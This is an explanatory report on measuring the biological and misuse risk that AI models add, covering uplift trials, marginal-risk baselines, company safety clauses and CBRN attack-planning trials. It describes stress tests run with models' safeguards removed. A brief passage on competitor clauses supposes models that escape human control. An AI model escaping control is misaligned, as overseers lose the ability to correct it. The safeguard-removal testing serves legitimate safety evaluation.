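# Measuring the Risk an AI Model Adds: Uplift Trials, Maximum-Capability Tests and Studies of Real Use

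## Three different questions about a model's risk

Developers and governments test new AI models for the harm people could do with them, and much of that testing concerns biology. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it on sets of expert questions and asks specialists to probe it. Sometimes the developer also runs an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who do the same work without it. After the release, the developer can look at what customers ask for. These methods measure different things, and the same model can look alarming on one measure and unremarkable on another.

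OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organizations in June 2026, after an outside evaluator, SecureBio, had tested it for biological risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test and outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. The virology test has 322 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, focuses on working out why experiments fail, and excludes overtly hazardous material. The comparison with experts is a little loose because they often answered only part of a test, but the gap is wide. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the experts' average on the virology test as 22.1% and that model's score as 58%.

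Such a score leaves open three questions about how dangerous the model is. The first is how much the model adds for a person who has the internet, since someone who wanted answers to the test questions could already search the literature. The second is the most the model could do, since the score came from one particular set-up and better prompts or tools might have raised it. The third is what users do with the model, including whether any of them ask about viruses at all. No customers took part in the test, so only records or observation can answer that question.

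### Risk, uplift and the evidence for each

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a hazard, whatever the cause. For epidemics, it includes harm from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with the model and a stated baseline without it, such as a world with only internet search or the models already available. This definition of marginal risk extends the one in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which was for models whose weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

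Some invented figures illustrate the difference between expected harm and marginal risk. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a harmful project, each has a 1% chance of success, and each success does 1,000 units of harm. Expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 units a year. If a new model raises the chance of success to 2%, expected harm becomes 200 units, of which 100 are the model's marginal risk. If five more groups also try because the model exists, expected harm is 15 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 300 units, and the marginal risk is 200. To estimate marginal risk, a researcher therefore needs to know the number of attempts and the harm each success does, as well as how much the model improves each attempt's chance of success.

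Uplift concerns the chance of success. It is the change that access to a model causes in people's performance, compared with a control group that does the same task without the model. Uplift can be zero or negative, for example when someone loses a week to a model's confident wrong answer. A control group is needed because people are poor judges of what they would have managed without the model. In an exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1, biologists worked with language-model specialists on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. They may have been right, but the exercise had no control group to check this.

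A maximum-capability test aims to measure the best performance a model can give. Testers remove obstacles and use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. SecureBio tested Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off and with OpenAI's advice on getting the most out of it, and also tested a variant without trained refusals. On one biosecurity task, that variant set a record, while the version with safeguards refused outright. These tests are also called upper-bound tests, but the name overstates what they establish, because a later tester may find a better prompt.

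Usage data are records of what people do with a deployed model, and the developer usually holds them. They can differ greatly from test results, partly because customers often have a different product from the one tested. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company's Fable 5 passed requests on virology and other dual-use subjects (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) to a weaker model, Opus 5, so a customer's question about viruses never reached the model with the frontier score. Tests of safeguards do not measure real use either. In SecureBio's tests, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, but these figures do not show how many customers send similar prompts. Models with downloadable weights may have no central record of use because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people can run them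 on their own machines, where the developer cannot observe them.

A high score for the model alone does not show how much a person gains from using it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask researchers to measure three conditions on the same task: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If the scores are 20, 60 and 50, access to the model has multiplied people's performance by 2.5, which is large uplift, but they still do worse with the model than the model does alone because they have failed to use, or have overruled, part of what it can do. Researchers would not see this gap in a trial that left out the AI-alone condition, or in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks that testers score the same way for every model), which does not measure how people perform.

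### How a trial turns into a number

Randomization means that chance decides who gets the model. Without it, people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better trained than those who do not, so their better results would be weak evidence of the model's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that if an organization's performance rises while its staff are taking up AI, some other change there may explain the rise. With randomization, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, and those differences matter less as the groups grow.

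Statisticians call the share of a group that reaches an outcome its "risk", even when the outcome is success at a task. The word has nothing to do with expected harm in this usage. The risk ratio divides the model group's share by the control group's share, so that 1 means no effect. The risk difference subtracts one share from the other, in percentage points, and there 0 means no effect. The two can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders:

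| Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1 point | 10 | 2.02 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 | 2.25 |

Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% doubles it and adds one percentage point. Raising it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds twenty points, so twenty times as many extra people succeed. Neither measure is always the right one. To count extra successes, an analyst multiplies the difference by the number of people who try, but a ratio can't give that count without the control group's rate. A one-point difference still matters when each success is a catastrophe. In the example of the ten groups, it doubled the expected harm. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks that are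 scored differently.

The odds ratio in the last column compares the odds of success in two groups, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It nearly equals the risk ratio (one group's chance of success divided by the other's) when success is rare, but is further from 1 when success is common. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. That ratio fits a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%, and reading it as "4.7 times as likely" overstates the effect in both cases.

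Ratios also become infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with the model does. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that calls for the highest scrutiny. This is sensible for a large trial, but in a small one the control group can have no successes by chance. If the true success rate is 1%, a control group of 50 people has about a 60% chance of having none.

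A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In a trial with 100 people per group, if 40 succeed without the model and 60 with it, the interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points, and the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 1.1 to 2.0. If only one person succeeds without the model and two with it, the difference could be from about −2 to 4 points and the ratio from about 0.2 to 22. The standard formulas are rough with counts this low, but no formula can give a precise estimate from three successes. Researchers could not tell from this second trial whether the model cuts the success rate by four-fifths or multiplies it by twenty.

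Researchers call an effect statistically significant when a result at least as large would be unlikely if the model made no difference. "Unlikely" usually means a probability below 5%, which roughly corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes "no effect". A non-significant result means only that the interval includes "no effect", and the same interval may also include very large effects.

Researchers disagree about how strict the cut-off for statistical significance should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets it at 0.5% for new causal claims, to keep out findings that don't hold up later. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 5% but ask for trials big enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their priority seems the better one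 for decisions about release, but trials of that size are expensive because they need many participants.

### Where the questions came from

The fear that language models could help malicious people make biological weapons took shape in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues trace it partly to papers published that year by Gopal, Soice and Sandbrink. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models added beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes, had urged people to consider this marginal risk when thinking about open models.

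*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al.), published by Google DeepMind in October 2023, proposed a broader approach that divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, the human-interaction layer covers the people who use the system and what happens to them, and the systemic-impact layer covers the surrounding society, economy and natural environment. The paper uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output, so finding out requires a study of people. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions, which requires a study of society more broadly.

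Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". In their framework, evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence, and the boundaries between layers are gradual. When a tester tries to force harmful output from a model, for instance, the output is evidence about capability, and the effort it took is evidence about human interaction.

The layers only partly match the three questions. Maximum-capability tests belong to the capability layer, and uplift trials to the human-interaction layer. Usage data can serve both the human-interaction and the systemic layer. But the layers group studies by what they examine, and none requires a baseline. A study of human interaction could find that a third of readers believed a model's false claims. To answer the marginal question, it would also have to measure how many would have believed the same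 claims from a website.

Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found few at the human-interaction and systemic layers. Evaluators continued to favour testing the model alone after that review. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question sets make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also argues in their favour that no other kind of evaluation allows easy numerical comparison over time and between laboratories.

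That advantage has shrunk as scores have risen. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. By November 2026, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had beaten the experts' 31% on a related test about human pathogens, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Once every listed model beats the experts, doing so is weak evidence of what the next model adds. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe SecureBio's aim as getting past "does the model know biology" to whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

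### Conflicting uses of "uplift"

Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI institute has used "uplift studies" only for work on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses "uplift" mainly in relation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no people involved. The guidelines themselves use "uplift" only for improvement and "treatment effect" for a change in either direction.

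A single document can use "uplift" in more than one sense. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 lists uplift trials among its methods, but it also reports "uplift" scores from 0 to 4 that experts gave after working with the model. On that scale, 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. SecureBio likewise reports "meaningful expert uplift" from Sol based on its own scientists' sessions with the model, and describes no control group. Such judgements are useful, particularly about where a model goes wrong, but the experts are estimating a difference they have not observed.

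From here on, "uplift" means only the change, up or down, in people's performance when they use the model, compared with a control group doing the same task without it. "Expert rating" means a score that an expert assigns after a conversation, and "gain in capability" means a better result from a newer model.

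## What the model is compared with

Uplift is one part of marginal risk, which also depends on the baseline the model is compared with. The same model can add a lot of risk compared with internet search but almost none compared with a rival's product. Developers have not agreed on which baseline to use, and the choice can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

### From uplift to marginal risk

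The earlier example treated all ten groups alike, but potential attackers differ in skill and resources, so a fuller calculation takes them one type at a time and adds up the results:

marginal risk = sum over types of actor of (N × a × Δs × H)

N is the number of actors of that type, and a is the chance that one of them makes an attempt in a given year. Δs is the change in an attempt's chance of success that the model causes, relative to the baseline. H is the harm that each success does. The figures in this table are invented:

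| Type of actor | Number | Chance of an attempt per year | Chance of success without and with the model | Harm per success | Marginal risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1%, 0.3% | 1,000 units | 2 units |
| Small trained groups | 100 | 1% | 2%, 5% | 10,000 units | 300 units |
| Large, well-funded programmes | 5 | 20% | 50%, 51% | 100,000 units | 1,000 units |

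The model triples untrained individuals' chance of success and barely changes the large programmes' chance, yet the programmes account for more than three-quarters of the marginal risk. A trial with untrained participants would detect the tripling but miss most of the marginal risk. But the ranking depends on the assumed numbers. If untrained people made a thousand attempts a year instead of one, their row would come to 2,000 units, more than the other two rows combined.

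Uplift trials measure Δs, and only for the kind of person who takes part. They also tend to cover one stage of a longer project. Suppose an attempt needs a sound plan and then successful execution. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 40% while the chance of executing it stays at 5%, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. The chance of a sound plan and the overall chance of success both double, but a gain of 20 percentage points in the first adds only one point to the second. If nobody can execute the plan, the overall gain is zero. Kapoor and colleagues raise this possibility for biological attacks, where access to information may not be a major barrier and it may be better to intervene at later stages.

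Trials don't measure N, a or H, so estimates of these have to come from elsewhere, such as records of past attacks or models of how a disease spreads. The formula also assumes that access to the AI model doesn't change the number of attempts. If access encourages more people to try, the chance of an attempt rises by Δa, and each type of actor contributes a further N × Δa × (chance of success with the model) × H. A trial cannot measure this term because the researchers recruit every participant to make the attempt.

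### Why analysts prefer a difference to a total

The difference between two risks is often easier to estimate than either risk alone. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an organization that has two people score each application and wants to replace one of them with an AI system. Nobody knows which of the old scores were right, so the organization can't measure the error rate of either arrangement, but it can still compare how consistently the two behave. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about catastrophes, which are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate the absolute risk reliably.

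This advantage is limited. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are unknown, a trial may show that a model doubles the risk from some group without showing how large that risk was originally. Comparison also relies on the baseline being acceptable. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process carries a tolerable level of risk, but admit that people often accept such processes only because nothing has gone badly wrong yet or because they have no better alternative.

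Governments have also taken up this approach. In its January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers to consider a model's impact beyond that of the alternatives people would have without it.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that a complete analysis of misuse should cover. They wrote them for open models, meaning those with downloadable weights, and worked through two cases. One was the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

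1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how people would carry it out, and who they are. Here they are individuals or online groups, and the victims are people they know or public figures.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with older techniques.
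3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit organization coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can train an open model further so that it depicts a particular person, and non-experts then find the result much easier to use than Photoshop.
5. **Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Cracking down on the distribution of versions made for this purpose is.
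6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Models already in circulation will remain open to misuse, whatever safeguards later models have.

They judged the marginal risk considerable. In their other case, automated searching for software security flaws, they judged it low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. They made that judgment in February 2024, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra's weights are not public, so it does not directly refute a finding about open models,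 but the assumption needs to be checked again before anyone relies on the 2024 judgment.

Kapoor and colleagues used the same steps to judge the earlier misuse studies, and found the analysis incomplete in six of seven. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk from open models, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. Their review helps explain why the debate had been so heated. One researcher could observe that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another that the same information is on the internet. Both would be right, but the first is describing the threat and the second the existing risk, and neither has measured how much risk the model adds.

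The fifth step accounts for how defenders react to new tools, which the formula leaves out. Their reactions may reduce the harm from a given capability. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps do not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### Five possible baselines

Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one reference point, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a new model gives some group an 11% chance of success at a harmful project, and that the group's chances with other resources are as follows (the figures are again invented):

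| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Change with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 2% | +9 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 3% | +8 points |
| Best open-weight model today | 7% | +4 points |
| Developer's previous model | 9% | +2 points |
| Best competing model | 10% | +1 point |

**Internet search only.** This baseline shows what the model adds to what people could do without AI. It is also close to the usual control group in an uplift trial. Amazon used it in its February 2025 framework, where the thresholds for biological and cyber risk concern help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Its weakness is that it leaves out the other AI models people can now use. If someone denied the new model would use another one instead, the nine points overstate what withholding it would achieve.

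**The technology of 2023.** A fixed date gives every later model the same reference point, and a 2023 baseline includes the modest help that early chatbots already gave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that let a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

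A new model is easiest to compare well with the developer's previous model, because the developer can run the same tests on both with the same tools. Williams and colleagues cite the British government's AI institute, which compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version in 2024. Such a comparison helps a developer judge whether its existing safeguards are still enough, but not whether the previous model was safe.

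**Competitors' models.** The argument for this baseline is that attackers can already use competitors' models, so a new model that is no more helpful gives them nothing new. But the comparison has to include the competitors' safeguards. In the table, the best competitor gives the group a 10% chance. If its safeguards block most harmful requests and lower that chance to 4%, releasing the new model without safeguards adds seven percentage points instead of one.

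Open-weight models make a firmer baseline than a competitor's online service because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Microsoft included open-weight models in the baseline described in its February 2025 framework. OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025 before releasing open weights of its own. A developer deciding whether to publish weights can also compare the open release with offering the same model online. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that the online version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

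### The dispute over pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which type they use.

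Supporters of a post-AI baseline can point out that a developer controls only its own models. If an equally capable and equally unguarded model is already free to download, withholding a new one deprives legitimate users of its benefits without protecting anyone. A comparison with a pre-AI baseline would still show a large risk and might lead the developer to withhold the model anyway.

However, every developer can reason this way at once. If two equally capable models would each raise a group's chance of success from 2% to 10%, each has a marginal risk of zero compared with a world that already has the other. Yet withdrawing both would cut the chance by eight percentage points. Even perfectly accurate post-AI comparisons can therefore miss the pair's entire effect.

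Risk can also build up over time. Suppose that fifteen models come out one after another, that each adds 5% to the risk left by the last, and that the risk was 100 units before the first. The risk after n releases is 100 × 1.05ⁿ:

| Release | Total risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 105 units | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 128 units | 5% | 28% |
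| 10th | 163 units | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 208 units | 5% | 108% |

If fifteen models are released one after another and each adds 5% to the current risk, the risk more than doubles. A rule that blocked any model adding more than 10% to the current risk would allow all fifteen. A rule that limited the total rise to 50% above the starting risk would block the ninth. Five developers could release all fifteen in a year if each released three. Smaller increases are harder to notice, but thirty releases that each add 2.5% would also slightly more than double the risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this build-up "risk creep".

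Real risk does not necessarily grow so smoothly. Some new models add no danger, safeguards may limit what others can do, and defences can improve. But a developer that compares each model only with the latest competitors would not notice if total risk were growing.

Much of the dispute is avoidable because the two baselines serve different purposes. A post-AI comparison helps determine whether holding back this particular model would reduce harm. A pre-AI comparison helps determine whether AI as a whole has made the situation unacceptable, and therefore whether governments or the industry should act together. A developer can report both, and should at least name the one it used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that disclosure, and also that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation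 is much harder to carry out because no single developer controls the total risk.

### Company policies that refer to competitors

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, counted thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. They found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some companies have gone beyond this comparison and reserved the right to weaken their own safeguards.

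Those six references differ in strength. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025 to its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Google DeepMind's September 2025 text allowed weaker security for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon only described comparing a model with existing tools, and Amazon did not mention other companies' models at all. The count of six therefore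 shows how common the comparison had become, but it is weak evidence of how many companies planned to weaken their protections.

Meta set the most demanding test of a model's contribution. In its February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two models were equally capable of causing the catastrophe, neither would reach that level, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

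Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. Anthropic argued that the extra risk from lowering its safeguards would be small in such a situation, and OpenAI argued that a competitor's unguarded model would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI's clause also required it to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition would still allow a large reduction in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of harmful requests and the competitor's blocked 60%, for example, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still meet it.

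#### GovAI's objection

Williams and colleagues argue that a company would have to establish three things before using such a clause, and that it could be mistaken about each.

Before lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor's model, a company would have to show that the model had passed the capability threshold. Companies find this hard even with their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model needed them. Competitors may also exaggerate in their announcements or report tests that are not comparable. A company that overestimates a competitor's model could lower its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

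Next, it would have to show that the competitor's safeguards were weaker. This would be hard because developers keep some safeguards secret, outsiders cannot detect all of them from the model's behaviour, and different techniques can give the same protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own safeguards.

Finally, it would have to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents, however, increase with the number of people exposed. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second model with the same fault harms its own users as well. A second model also adds to the risk of loss of control. If each of two models independently has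 a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

The objections about information are weakest when the competitor's model has open weights, because anyone can download it, test it and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Companies have also sometimes tested each other's closed models. The argument about total risk is the strongest part of the case because it holds even with perfect information. It also explains why the companies' reasoning is more plausible for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because an attacker needs only one source of help, while each additional user of a faulty model is another person who might be harmed.

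Williams and colleagues foresee standards slipping even if companies measure everything correctly. One careless developer could set off a rapid round of cuts to standards, or many small cuts, each reasonable on its own, could add up unnoticed.

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but in ways that tend to keep safety standards from falling. Under a European transport principle called GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The transport rule also suits cases where a new system replaces an old one, such as the signalling on a railway line. But a new AI model is usually added to the models already in use, so total risk can rise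 even if each model is as safe as the last.

#### The clauses in late 2026

Anthropic has since dropped its clause, in a February 2026 rewrite of the policy. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. The clause had been an exception to a commitment to bring the absolute risk of Anthropic's own models down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The rewrite removed that commitment too, so the company has less need of an exception. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

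The new policy mostly adds disclosure and oversight. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says these reports assess both overall and marginal risk. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

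Anthropic has also made commitments that raise its standards depending on where its competitors stand, mainly for models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Williams and colleagues found the same difficulty in the old clause.

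OpenAI kept its clause for longer. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber risk. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to the April 2025 update, which contains the clause.

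The wording given above for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from 2025 and may have changed since. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed one such passage, which had made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as apparently allowing a company to judge its security measures against open models, but they find it less clear whether a company may do the same for its safety measures.

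## Controlled trials with written and computer tasks

To see whether a model helps with an attack, researchers can ask people to plan one, since they can't let anyone carry it out. In the trials described here, participants write a plan or protocol, or solve problems at a computer, and nobody handles dangerous material.

### How a planning trial runs

Amazon tested an unreleased model in one of the largest of these trials. The trial covered the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe each step in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

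The researchers wanted participants with a little scientific training, reasoning that someone with none could not act on a model's advice and that a specialist might not need it. For three domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain had no minimum. More than 7,000 people received invitations, more than 2,000 registered, and the study included 527, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

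The researchers then divided participants into groups with and without the model, and tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. People without the model had an ordinary internet search engine. Everyone in a domain worked on the same scenario, with an invented attacker's life story, a budget and a goal. The goal was to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear domain, where it was to obtain and smuggle material. Participants had six hours to fill in a form covering each stage of the plan.

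Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and facilitators had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". Blinding matters because a grader who expects AI to help may be more generous to plans written with it. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime scored each plan, and another expert joined if their scores were far apart. The technical experts rated each stage's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The terrorism and crime experts rated practical matters, such as the chance that security forces would stop the plot. The researchers could then compare the groups' average scores.

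### From no detectable effect to a ratio of 2.5

The first trials, published in 2024, found no clear uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND study in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks. The study randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from around the summer of 2023. Experts then rated how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

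A trial with 15 cells can reliably detect only a very large effect. If seven cells have a model and eight do not, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the cells' scores. Cells with a model also complained of refusals, errors and vague answers, so their results partly reflect the safeguards of 2023.

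OpenAI's trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, compared using GPT-4 plus the web with using the web alone. According to a summary by Gupta and colleagues, the trial found at most mild uplift, and no difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because a researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model has no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so ten outcomes would each be tested at the 0.5% level. This makes false alarms less likely but real effects harder to detect.

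Walsh (2024) warned that the findings from RAND's experiment and another early one "should not be considered conclusive", because both had extensive limitations, which their reports acknowledged. The warning was reasonable, and the trials are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable.

Few developers followed with their own trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only Anthropic.

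Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten outside contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the ratios to the control group's score as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53 under the same version of the scoring guide.

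Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That caution was justified because the ratio is uncertain. Anthropic reports each average with a margin, such as 63% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.7, which includes 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.1 to 2.5.

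The upper line, a ratio of 5, was less useful because no model could have reached it in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The highest possible ratio falls as the control group's score rises, so a developer that sets its threshold as a ratio needs to check that the threshold is still attainable.

Participants also received credit for partly correct plans. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error, so all three groups would have scored zero if only plans free of critical errors had counted as successes.

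Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an update to RAND's result and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of the change, since the ratio rose from one Claude model to the next under the same scoring guide. But Anthropic had removed the safeguards, and its participants, task and graders also differed from RAND's, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the change came from the models.

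### Novices, experts and models working alone

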